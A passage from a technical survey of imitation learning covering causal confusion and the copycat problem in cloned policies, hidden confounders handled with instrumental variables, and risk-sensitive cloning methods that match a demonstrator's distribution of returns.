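| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

"Perplexity" here is the average negative log probability of the recorded action. The two values correspond to a typical probability of 0.43 with history and 0.37 without, so history improved the predictions even though it made the driving worse. The collision counts vary too much to prove the decline in driving on their own, but all three driving measures were worse with history. Wang and colleagues had also disturbed the navigation system every 30 seconds to record recoveries, but this did not prevent the problem.

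### Choosing among possible causes

If the input has $n$ variables, each of which may or may not influence the demonstrator, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train a policy for every set at once, using a single network:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

Here $X$ is the input and $G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros. The product $X \odot G$ blanks out every variable whose entry in $G$ is zero. Training uses a new random $G$ each time, so the network learns to act with any subset of its inputs.

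The engineer then intervenes, either by running the policies for different choices of $G$ and comparing their returns, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. Thirty variables allow over a billion choices of $G$, too many to try, so the method uses linear regression to give each variable a weight that reflects how much better the policies do when they use it.

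On MountainCar and Hopper, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost reward. GAIL, the adversarial method, did as well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 runs. Asking the demonstrator also worked on these two tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it failed on the Atari games.

The method has two drawbacks. Comparing returns requires someone to score whole runs, which plain imitation doesn't. The method also needs input variables that separate the causes of the demonstrator's actions from irrelevant information. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed the two, the return after questioning the demonstrator fell from −140 to −165. Pixels have the same problem, so for Atari the researchers first had to train another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers.

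Finding the causes of the actions from the recordings would take less work, but this failed in a test on MountainCar. The test measured how much information each variable gives about the next action once the previous state and action are known. The irrelevant variable scored highest, at 0.027 bits, while the two true causes scored 0.013 and 0.019 bits. The true causes add little information because the current state follows almost entirely from the previous state and action.

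### The copycat problem

The most common form of causal confusion is repeating the last action. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the driver makes 600 decisions and changes action once. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is right 99.8% of the time, but when it drives on its own, it never leaves the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem. A network can copy the previous action even when that action isn't an input, because it can infer the action from two consecutive frames.

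To check whether cloned policies were copying their past actions, Wen and colleagues tried to predict each action from the previous nine, without any observations. They tested six simulated robots whose policies received joint positions from two frames. On all six, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and on Hopper the prediction error was one-eighth as large. Policies with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward, and some of the cloned HalfCheetah policies never got the robot moving.

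One remedy is to withhold information about the past during training. ChauffeurNet, a driving policy, was trained with the car's past positions removed from half of the examples. Wen and colleagues instead penalize the policy for keeping information about the previous action. A second network is trained to predict that action from the policy's internal features, while the policy is trained to make the prediction harder. The second network also receives the correct next action as input. Without that input, the penalty would remove whatever information the previous and next actions share, which is most of what the policy needs.

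This, together with a general limit on how much information the features carry, raised the reward on Hopper from 293 to 1,086. Hiding the older frames gave 223, DAgger with 1,000 questions gave 1,120, and the demonstrator earned 1,780. On Humanoid, the reward rose only from 565 to 671, while the demonstrator earned 4,963. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet on tasks with camera images.

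On Hopper, the penalty alone more than doubled the reward, to 683, but made the error on held-out demonstrations about ten times larger. An engineer who chose the policy with the lower held-out error would have kept the copycat policy.

### Memory in recent robots

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, including searching drawers for a key and putting exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl. Policies that used only the current images succeeded in 14.4% of runs, while policies that also used past images succeeded in 12.8%. The policy with history sometimes made the dropping motion over the bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

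In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite fault, finding that recent diffusion policies often make too little use of past actions. They train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. On Sobol Mark and colleagues' four tasks, this raised the average to 31.8%, with most of the gain on two of them. The method helps when past movements show how far the task has progressed, but an arm pulls away from the marshmallows in the same way whether or not it has picked any up.

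Sobol Mark and colleagues blame the poor coverage of possible histories described earlier. In a simulated task of entering a password, they trained the network to estimate how many buttons the robot had pressed, which was exactly the information it needed from the history. The estimates became more accurate on held-out demonstrations but much less accurate in the policy's own runs, and success fell from 56% to 19%. Predicting longer action chunks did help. Their method, which replaces the full history with a few key images chosen by a general vision-language model, such as the moment a drawer opens, reached 53.6% success.

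Researchers still disagree about the effect of freezing the part of the network that processes images. Torne and colleagues train this part on short histories and then freeze it, purely to save time. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that the freezing itself accounts for some of the improvement, while Sobol Mark and colleagues found that it substantially hurt performance.

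### Whether the problem is really causal

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that causal confusion is covariate shift. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the recorded data include every relevant variable. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the demonstrator, behavior cloning would therefore separate the causes of the demonstrator's actions from variables that merely accompany them, without any causal method. The brake light and the brake differ in the frames where the driver starts or stops braking, but those frames are rare. Feedback makes the shift so severe because when the policy brakes by mistake, the mistake becomes part of its next input, and it brakes again.

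A result from Sobol Mark and colleagues on a mug-swapping task supports this view. More demonstrations at first made the policy with full history worse, but with enough of them it matched their own method. Spencer and colleagues agree that an unrecorded cause is different, because it can spoil a policy even with unlimited data. This difference matters more to an engineer than what the problem is called, because more varied data can fix causal confusion but can't provide information that was never recorded.

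### New goals in familiar scenes

A policy that extrapolates from its current movement can score well on recorded traffic, because most cars keep moving as they were. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) removed this advantage by changing the destination. They took 3,888 scenes recorded by Waymo, kept the first second of each, and used the lane map to add other reachable goals, such as a left turn where the original car went straight, which gave 9,096 scenes. The planner, trained on human driving, proposes six paths and normally follows the most likely one.

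The planner reached the goal in 51.0% of runs on the original scenes and 20.6% with the added goals. That drop overstates the planner's fault, because the planner isn't given the goal and so has no information that it should turn. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran it on whichever of its six paths ended nearest the goal, and it still reached the goal in only 30.8% of runs. Copying the initial movement probably explains part of this low rate, but turns and lane changes are also harder and rarer than driving straight.

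They then added reinforcement learning, with the goal as an input and a reward for reaching it. Completion rose to 49.6%, but collisions rose from 15.6% to 22.3% and departures from the road from 8.9% to 26.8%. Most cars that had got stuck now moved, and many of them crashed. Making the penalties for collisions and departures five times larger hardly changed the combined total of the two.

### Robots that don't need their instructions

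Many robot policies take a written instruction along with the camera images. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained one such policy without instructions and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks, with 50 runs per task. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for the same policy trained with instructions. A gap that small could be due to chance.

The explanation lies in how people collect the data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so a picture of a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet". Lian and colleagues express this as

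$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction $\ell$ once the scene $v$ is known. The left side is how much knowing the instruction then reduces uncertainty about the action $a$. If every scene has only one task, both sides are zero, and the network can fit the training data equally well without using the instruction. If four tasks are equally likely in each scene, the right side is 2 bits.

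On a set of tasks where the same scene fit several instructions, the policy with instructions had a 97.4% success rate, compared with 9.8% for the policy without them. The model can therefore learn to use language when the data requires it. In unfamiliar scenes, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took models trained with instructions and changed the instructions at test time. Without any instructions, three well-known models still succeeded in 69.1%, 18.5% and 51.7% of runs, down from 94% or more. When Fang and colleagues asked for a different, feasible task in the same scene, the best of the three, π0.5, did the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9%. Removing the old task's object from the scene raised the models' average success on one group of new tasks from 20% to 40%.

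A policy can also use the objects in view to infer how much of a task is done. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every demonstration of packing a fast-food order began with two burgers, and the operator packed one before the fries. When a test began with one burger on the table, the robots skipped it and went straight for the fries.

The most direct remedy is to record several different tasks in each scene. For existing data, Lian and colleagues reward the network for actions that help it infer the instruction better than it could from the scene alone. Together with a change to the network's design, this raised the success rate on another simulated benchmark from 55.2% to 66.5%. Fang and colleagues compute the action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference, which raised π0.5's success rate on the new tasks from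 13.2% to 21.7%.

### When the driver knew something the record lacks

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the recorded situation and the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes on seeing the tail light of the car ahead, when the light is missing from the record. A policy trained on this record can learn how often the driver brakes but not when to brake. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that remedies for covariate shift that reweight or widen the set of training states do not change the recorded relationship between observation and action. If a hidden confounder has distorted that relationship, these remedies spread the distortion to more states.

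The right remedy depends on whether the demonstrator could see the factor missing from the policy's observations. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, considers a stop sign that the driver sees but the car's sensors miss. A single frame may not reveal the sign, but if the surrounding cars all slow down, a policy with memory can infer that it should slow down too. This works only if the missing fact affects what the policy observes and lasts long enough for the policy to infer it.

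Cloning a policy on histories is still risky, because the histories include the driver's actions. Suppose one junction in ten has a sign, and the driver brakes at 90% of junctions with a sign and 2% of those without. In the recorded data, the probability of a sign is 0.83 when the driver brakes, compared with 0.10 overall. If the learner brakes by accident, its braking is not evidence of a sign, so the probability is still 0.10. But the cloned policy responds as though it were 0.83 and keeps braking. Swamy proposes training on the learner's own runs, as DAgger and GAIL do, so that the training histories include the learner's mistakes.

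### When nobody could see it

Wind on a drone is different, because the pilot doesn't choose to be blown sideways. Let $s$ be the drone's distance to the right of its intended line. Part of that distance, $z$, was there before the current gust, and part, $u$, comes from the gust, so $s = z + u$. Suppose the two parts are independent and vary equally. The pilot corrects half of any offset, but the gust is still blowing, so the recorded sideways movement is

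$$a = -0.5s + u = -0.5z + 0.5u.$$

The two halves cancel, so the recordings show no overall relationship between $s$ and $a$. Behavior cloning would produce a policy that never corrects, no matter how many flights it was trained on.

The solution is an instrumental variable, a recorded quantity that is related to the current state $s$, unrelated to the hidden noise, and linked to the action $a$ only through the state. In this example, the drone's position before the gust, $z$, meets these conditions. When $z$ is 1 meter larger, $s$ is on average 1 meter larger and $a$ is on average 0.5 meters lower. Dividing the change in $a$ by the change in $s$ gives −0.5, which is the pilot's true rule.

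Both kinds of confounder can occur together. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe an airline whose experts set profit margins using seasonal demand, which they know but the data omits. Fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the experts at the time, also move the recorded prices. Their method looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

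$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $k$ is the number of steps after which the noise is independent of its earlier values. The older history, $h_{t-k}$, is the instrument. The computer first learns to generate the next $k$ steps from it, then fits the policy to those generated steps. Because the policy uses the history, it can also infer something about the season.

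In a simulated version of the airline, plain cloning and cloning with history both did about as badly as a random policy. A method that corrected only for the noise did better, and Shao and colleagues' method did best. Its lead almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old contains little information about the current season.

Instruments are useful only when the noise lasts long enough to affect both the state and the action. If every gust lasted a single step, ordinary cloning would average it out. The method also assumes that the noise is simply added to the intended action, which Shao and colleagues say rules out much of healthcare. An engineer generally can't verify $k$ from the data, although *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) offers a test of whether a proposed instrument is valid. When the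 demonstrators are people, reaction delay can also link an older state directly to the action, which violates the last condition for an instrument if the policy uses only the current state.

### A short diagnostic

To check a suspicious input, such as the brake light, the engineer first removes it, retrains the policy on the same demonstrations and records the held-out error. The engineer then randomizes the input to the original policy, using the light from an unrelated frame or the instruction from another task, and measures how much the policy's actions change. Finally, the engineer runs the original and retrained policies from the same starting points, in a simulator if necessary.

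Retraining without an input shows whether the task requires it. If the held-out error rises but the driving improves, the original policy was probably relying on that input wrongly. Randomizing an input shows whether this particular policy uses it. If randomizing an instruction hardly changes the actions, the policy is ignoring it, and the engineer needs scenes in which the correct action depends on the instruction.

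Neither check can reveal an input that was never recorded. To look for one, the engineer can have the demonstrator do the task using only the policy's inputs, for example by driving from the car's camera images. If the demonstrator now misses stop signs, the policy needs another sensor or a memory. If the demonstrator drives as well as before but the policy still drives worse, the engineer can compare an ordinary fit with an instrumental-variable fit. If the instrument is valid, a large difference between the two, like the 0 and −0.5 in the drone example, suggests noise that nobody could see.

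## Copying people whose attitude to risk changes

An investor who is ahead for the year may accept a gamble that the same investor would refuse after a loss. If a policy trained to copy the investor doesn't take the gains so far as an input, it mixes bold and cautious choices whether it is ahead or behind. It can earn the same as the investor on average and still end up with the worst results much more often.

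### The right average with the wrong risks

A game has two stages. The player first receives 0 or 2 points with equal probability. The player then chooses between a sure 1 point and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 points, also with equal probability. One person always takes the sure point after receiving 0 and always gambles after receiving 2.

A clone that isn't given the points so far can learn only that the person gambled in half of the games, so it gambles half the time, whatever happened in the first stage. The table gives the probability of each final total.

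| Final total | Person | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Both average 2 points, but the clone ends with 0 in one game in eight, and the person never does. Their totals both have a variance of 1.5, so comparing the spread would not reveal the difference.

The averages match because an average return depends only on how often each state and action occur at each step:

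$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)$$

$d_t(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. The person and the clone both start with 2 points half the time and both gamble half the time, so these probabilities are the same for both. The person's attitude to risk shows in which later choices follow which first results, and the formula leaves this out. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, note that most imitation methods, including behavior cloning and GAIL, aim to match $d_t$. Matching it guarantees the same average return as the person for any reward function, but doesn't guarantee the same risk.

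Adding the running total to the state fixes the copy, because the record then contains two situations, 0 points so far and 2 points so far, and the person always acts the same way in each.

### Two ways to compare returns

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst given fraction of runs. For a fraction $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

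where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return a fraction $u$ of the way along when all the runs are sorted from worst to best. The worst quarter of the person's games all end with 1 point, so CVaR at one quarter is 1. In the clone's worst quarter, half the games end with 0 and half with 1, which gives 0.5.

The result depends on $\alpha$. At one half, the person and the clone both have a CVaR of 1. A policy that never gambles finishes with 1 or 3 points, so it has the same average as the person, 2, and the same CVaR at one quarter, 1, even though the person always takes the gamble after a 2.

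The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions:

$$\mathcal{W}(p,q) = \int \left|F_p(x) - F_q(x)\right|dx$$

Here $F_p(x)$ is the fraction of runs under $p$ with a return of at most $x$. The distance is the smallest average amount, in points, that returns must move to turn one distribution into the other. The fractions for the person and the clone differ by 1/8 from 0 to 4 points, so the distance is 0.5. Changing the probability $q$ that the clone gambles does not reduce the distance, which is $q/2 + (1-q)/2 = 0.5$ for every $q$.

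If the Wasserstein distance is at most $\epsilon$, the averages differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the CVaRs at level $\alpha$ differ by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$.

### Gains and losses so far

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already won €1,000, and to take the €50 if they have won nothing. Economists call this decreasing risk aversion. Some people do the opposite and gamble to win back a loss. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and often take risks to avoid a loss.

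A utility function $U$ can describe the first pattern. It gives the value a person places on each final total $G$, and the person chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$. If $U$ is a straight line, the person cares only about the average total. If $U$ flattens as the total rises, the person avoids risk, and if it gets steeper, the person seeks risk.

The person's willingness to gamble changes during the two-stage game, but a single utility function explains both choices: $U(0)=0$, $U(1)=2$, $U(2)=3$, $U(3)=3.5$ and $U(4)=5$. After a 0, the sure point is worth 2 and the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. After a 2, the sure point is worth 3.5 and the gamble is worth 4 on average.

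Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people from their lab what they would do in a five-step game with known odds. The game has four levels, and the higher ones pay more. At each step, a player can stay for the normal pay, take double pay with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or give up the pay for a one-in-three chance of moving up. Ten people's answers depended on the money won so far. The participants only described their choices and did not play the game, and the group was small and knew such problems well. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern is easy to find, but it does not show how common the pattern is.

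It is also hard to identify someone's utility function from these data. Lazzati and Metelli calculated what share of the achievable utility each person would have lost through their choices if they had a given utility function. The average loss was 28% for a straight line and 13% for a square-root curve, which is risk-averse. It was 22% for curves fitted to each person's own answers about single gambles. A questionnaire about one-off gambles may therefore be a poor guide to how people make a series of decisions, although the square root may just suit this game. For three of the participants, a risk-averse, a neutral and a risk-seeking curve all fit to within about 1%, so almost nothing could be inferred about their attitude to risk from their choices.

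### Matching the whole distribution

An engineer who only wants to copy the person does not need to identify the utility function. In return distribution matching, which Lazzati and Metelli propose in their paper of that name, the aim is to find the policy whose returns are closest to the person's in Wasserstein distance:

$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{W}\big(\eta^{\pi},\, \eta^{\pi^*}\big)$$

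Here $\eta^{\pi}$ is the distribution of returns under policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the person's policy.

They chose the Wasserstein distance because it treats a return of 1.99 as nearly the same as a return of 2. Total variation, a stricter measure, treats the two as completely different. They prove that, under total variation, some tasks with three states and 21 steps would need more than a million demonstrations for an accurate copy.

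Their simplest algorithm is risk-sensitive behavior cloning, or RS-BC. It assumes a limited number of states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Round every reward to the nearest multiple of a small number, $\theta$.
2. Go through each demonstration and add up the rounded rewards before each step. This gives the running total, $g$.
3. For each step $h$, state $s$ and running total $g$, count how often the person took each action $a$. Call this count $M_h(s,g,a)$.
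4. When the policy acts, keep the same running total and choose each action as often as the person did in that situation:

$$\hat{\pi}_h(a \mid s,g) = \frac{M_h(s,g,a)}{\sum_{a'} M_h(s,g,a')}$$

If the record contains no matching situation, the policy chooses among all the actions with equal probability.

In 1,000 recorded rounds of the two-stage game, about 500 would have a running total of 2 at the second stage. The person gambled in all of them, so the copy gambles with probability 1.

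RS-BC is ordinary behavior cloning with the step and the running total added to the state. The copy needs no other information about the past to match the person's distribution of returns, even if the person's choices depend on the whole history. Suppose that, at some step, the copy is as likely as the person to be in each combination of state and running total. In each combination, the copy takes each action as often as the person does on average. Their rewards and next states then have the same probabilities, so they also match at the next step, and by the end they have the same distribution of returns.

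Rounding keeps the table of counts to a reasonable size. Without it, every possible history could have a different total and need its own entry. Rounding adds at most $H\theta$ to the Wasserstein distance. With five steps and $\theta = 0.05$, the added distance is at most 0.25, and rounding leaves only 101 possible totals between 0 and 5.

### What the algorithm needs to know about rewards

Unlike ordinary behavior cloning, RS-BC requires the reward for every state, action and step, both to process the demonstrations and to track the total reward while it runs. These rewards are easy to get in trading, where records show the profit on each deal, but in lane keeping there is no record of how well the driver thinks the trip is going at each step.

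The total also has to be the one the person was responding to. RS-BC starts this total at zero in every run, but a trader who lost heavily yesterday may start today with a different attitude to risk. If the trader responds to the year's profit but the engineer totals only the day's, the copy again averages bold and cautious choices.

Lazzati and Metelli also studied the case where the reward is unknown. The aim is to match the person's distribution of returns under every possible reward function. If the engineer knows how the environment responds to each action, the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the two researchers do not have a practical algorithm for this case.

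### The simulations

Lazzati and Metelli compared the methods on 50 randomly generated tasks of each kind, with programs as demonstrators. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the demonstrator's returns and the copy's. Each task had five steps, so returns could range from 0 to 5.

| Demonstrator and task | Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the past, 2 states | Behavior cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
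| Uses the past, 2 states | RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Markovian, 2 states | Behavior cloning | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Markovian, 2 states | RS-BC | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Uses the past, 300 states | Behavior cloning | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.174 |
| Uses the past, 300 states | RS-BC | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.166 |

In the first comparison, behavior cloning hardly improved after 300 demonstrations, because more data cannot make up for the missing running total. When the demonstrator was Markovian, using only the current state, cloning did only slightly better than the method that included the unnecessary running total.

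Both methods did poorly with 300 states. RS-BC probably had too little data. At the last step, there are up to 24,300 combinations of state and running total, but 10,000 demonstrations contain only 10,000 decisions at that step. The policy presumably often finds no match in the demonstrations and chooses at random.

A second algorithm, RS-KT, avoids this problem if the engineer knows how the environment responds to each action. It uses the demonstrations only to estimate the person's distribution of returns, then searches for a policy that produces the same distribution. The number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the number of states. In the 300-state tasks, the estimate of the demonstrator's returns was within 0.008 after 10,000 demonstrations, so the returns of RS-KT's policy could be off by at most about twice that. But RS-KT doesn't try to copy the person's actions, so it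 may choose a policy that achieves the same returns in a way the person would have objected to.

These simulations support the theory but do not show how much a running total helps with real people. The demonstrators were random programs, and even cloning's error of 0.068 is small compared with a range of 5 points. An engineer who knows the rewards can check with little effort by fitting the policy with and without the running total. If the total does not improve predictions on held-out demonstrations, the person probably isn't using it. If it does, the engineer still has to run the policy, because a copycat shortcut like those in the previous section can also improve the fit.

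### Earlier methods that target the worst runs

Researchers first approached the problem by adding CVaR to GAIL, the adversarial method that trains a learner against a discriminator. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL's policies had more very bad runs than their demonstrators on several simulated robot tasks. Their method, risk-averse imitation learning, adds a penalty to GAIL's objective:

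$$\text{GAIL's objective} + \lambda \cdot \text{CVaR of the learner's cost}$$

The discriminator assigns a high cost to runs that look unlike the demonstrator's. The CVaR is taken over the tenth of runs with the highest cost, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

On Humanoid, the average return over the worst tenth of runs was 1,299 for GAIL, 4,640 for RAIL and 4,591 for the demonstrator. On Hopper, the figures were 1,348, 3,728 and 2,675. Each figure averages only five runs, the worst tenth of 50. RAIL was much safer than the demonstrator on Hopper, which may be desirable but means that it did not copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Santara and colleagues say they aimed to reduce risk whatever the demonstrator's preferences were.

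Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, criticize RAIL for comparing the learner's worst runs with the demonstrator's average ones. Their method, RS-GAIL, compares the worst runs of both and aims for a CVaR at least as good as the demonstrator's. They also prove that matching average behavior to within a distance $\delta$ can leave a gap of $\delta/\alpha$ in CVaR, which is $20\delta$ for the worst 5% of runs.

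Lacotte and colleagues could not reproduce GAIL's poor results on its worst runs. They were not surprised, because the simulated robots were deterministic and the only randomness came from the policies. They therefore added noise to their own tests. The table shows their results on CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, and the push is sometimes much stronger than intended.

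| Policy | Average return | Average over the worst 30% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 333 | 294 |
| GAIL | 296 | 109 |
| RAIL | 315 | 163 |
| RS-GAIL | 319 | 208 |

GAIL achieved 89% of the demonstrator's average return but only 37% of the demonstrator's return on the worst runs. RS-GAIL did better on both, though its lead over RAIL was not always statistically clear. On another task, Pendulum, no method came close to the demonstrator. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for each task, more than the 1 to 20 in the original GAIL experiments, because only the worst runs provide information about the tail.

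Both methods match CVaR at a single level, so the policy that never gambles in the two-stage game could count as a perfect copy. They also produce Markovian policies, which cannot respond to the running total unless the engineer adds it to the state. Like GAIL, both methods need practice runs. *RAMAC* (2025) avoids these by adding a CVaR term to a behavior-cloning loss and training on recorded data, but the engineer still chooses how cautious the policy should be.

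### Inferring a person's attitude from behavior

Other research tries to infer how a person weighs risks, so that a computer can predict what the person would do in other situations. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) models people as using a coherent risk measure, a broad class that includes the plain average, CVaR and the worst case.

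Every measure in the family is the average outcome under the most pessimistic probabilities in some set. For CVaR at one quarter, the set allows each outcome's probability to be multiplied by up to 4, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. For the clone in the two-stage game, the most pessimistic probabilities are 1/2 for 0 points, up from 1/8, and 1/2 for 1 point, up from 1/4, which gives an average of 0.5, as before. Inferring someone's attitude to risk therefore means finding the set of probabilities that best explains their choices.

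Singh and colleagues tested this on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front began one of four maneuvers at random, such as braking or accelerating. The researchers fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the method in a simpler simulation of the same task.

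The new model predicted the gap between the cars with 2.6% to 22.0% less error, depending on the driver, than a model that assumed people care only about the average. The error fell most for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the chance of the leader braking were between 0.5 and 0.85, when it was really 0.3. It fell least for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and showed no particular aversion to risk.

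The participants did not know the odds, so the first driver may have been cautious or may simply have overestimated the chance of braking. For predicting the next minute of the same game, the reason hardly matters. But if someone told the driver that the true chance was 0.3, a mistaken driver would close the gap and a cautious one would not. (Whether caution itself can be an error is a question for the next section.)

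Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar fitted a model based on prospect theory by adjusting its parameters to make the observed actions more likely. Singh and colleagues object that this approach requires choosing the form of the risk measure and the utility function in advance. The model also assumes that the demonstrator is Markovian, meaning that their choices depend only on the current state, so it cannot represent someone who becomes bolder as their winnings grow.

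Researchers have more recently studied cases where the rewards themselves vary. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) infer a distribution of rewards for each state and action from recorded demonstrations. They look for rewards under which the person is no more likely than the learner to fall below any given return. They then train the policy to do well in the worst 5% of cases. They normally choose that level themselves instead of inferring it from the person, so the policy's caution partly reflects their choice.

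### Three reasons to be more careful

Suppose a driver used to stay two car lengths behind the car in front and now stays four. The driver may have become more cautious, or the road may have become icy. An imitation learner might also keep four lengths because its estimate of how much the driver dislikes being close is uncertain. These three cases can look identical in a recording, but they need different remedies.

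If the person's attitude to risk has changed, the engineer needs to know what it depends on. If it depends on the running total, adding that total to the state is enough. If it has shifted over years, as with a doctor who gains experience, the engineer should either add the date to the policy's inputs or train the policy only on recent demonstrations. A later section covers records that contain this kind of gradual shift.

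Uncertainty about what the person wants is a fact about the learner. Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik addressed it in 2020 with Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning. Their method first uses the demonstrations to give a probability to each possible reward function, $R$. It then chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J_R(\pi)\big],$$

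where $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return if $R$ is the true reward function. The CVaR here covers the worst fraction of possible reward functions, whereas in RAIL it covers the unluckiest runs.

For example, suppose a driver never used the bus lane in the demonstrations. The learner assigns a probability of 0.9 to the driver not minding the bus lane, which would make using it worth 10 points, and 0.1 to the driver objecting strongly, which would make it worth -40 points. The normal lane is worth 4 points either way. The bus lane is better on average, at 5 points, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ it scores $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-40) = 0.5$, so the policy stays in the normal lane. A single answer from the driver could remove this uncertainty, unlike the luck in the two-stage game. A later section covers when a policy should ask.

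### When the danger rises

Suppose a failed gamble in the two-stage game now loses 10 points instead of scoring 0, and nothing in the policy's input reflects the change. The person hears about the new rule and takes the sure point every time. The copy with the running total still gambles after every 2, so it finishes with −8 in a quarter of games. It learned from the person's choices at the old stakes, and we can't infer from those what the person would choose at the new ones.

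Including the stakes in the input would not solve this. Every recorded game had the same stakes, so the demonstrations do not show how the policy should respond to different ones. A neural network will still produce an action, which may be cautious or reckless. RS-BC would find no match in the record and gamble half the time, however large the possible loss. The same would happen in a longer game once a loss had taken the running total below anything the person had experienced. Unfamiliarity does not in itself make either policy more careful, so engineers have to build in that caution separately.

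An inferred utility function does better if the engineer supplies the new odds, because the computer can then work out new choices. However, the old choices may not determine the function closely enough. Imagine two people who both have $U(0)=0$ and $U(2)=3$, but one has $U(1)=2$ and the other $U(1)=2.9$. After a 0, both take the sure point when the gamble has even odds. If the chance of winning rises to 0.8, the gamble is worth 2.4, so the first person takes it and the second does not. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this kind of ambiguity can arise when either the odds or the rewards change. Demonstrations from several environments reduce it, which in this game means recording the person at various odds and stakes, including some large losses. Simulated losses cost less to record, but people may not respond to them as they would to real ones.

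*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also separates changes in attitude from changes in the environment. Its agent learns by reinforcement, so it keeps receiving rewards and can adapt to either change. A clone can't adapt this way because it receives no rewards after training.

A demonstrator may take a risk and avoid harm only by luck. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a test in which the demonstrator takes a risky action twice and happens to miss an inescapable trap. The learner has to weigh copying the whole run against the chance of falling into the trap, which it can do only because its model of the task includes the trap. A clone can't do this because it has only the recording. If each risky action had a 10% chance of ending in the trap, 81% of recordings of two such actions would contain no sign of danger.

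## Handling poor human decisions in the data

A policy that imitates people also learns their mistakes. The harm depends on how many mistakes they make and, even more, on whether different people make the same ones.

### Scattered and shared errors

Suppose many people face a decision with one right action and two wrong ones, and 60% choose correctly while the rest split evenly between the wrong actions. With enough data, behavior cloning learns the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A clone that picks actions at random with these probabilities is wrong 40% of the time, like the people it copied, while a clone that takes the most common action is always right. In a task with ten such decisions, the clone that picks at random gets all ten right in only 0.6% of runs.

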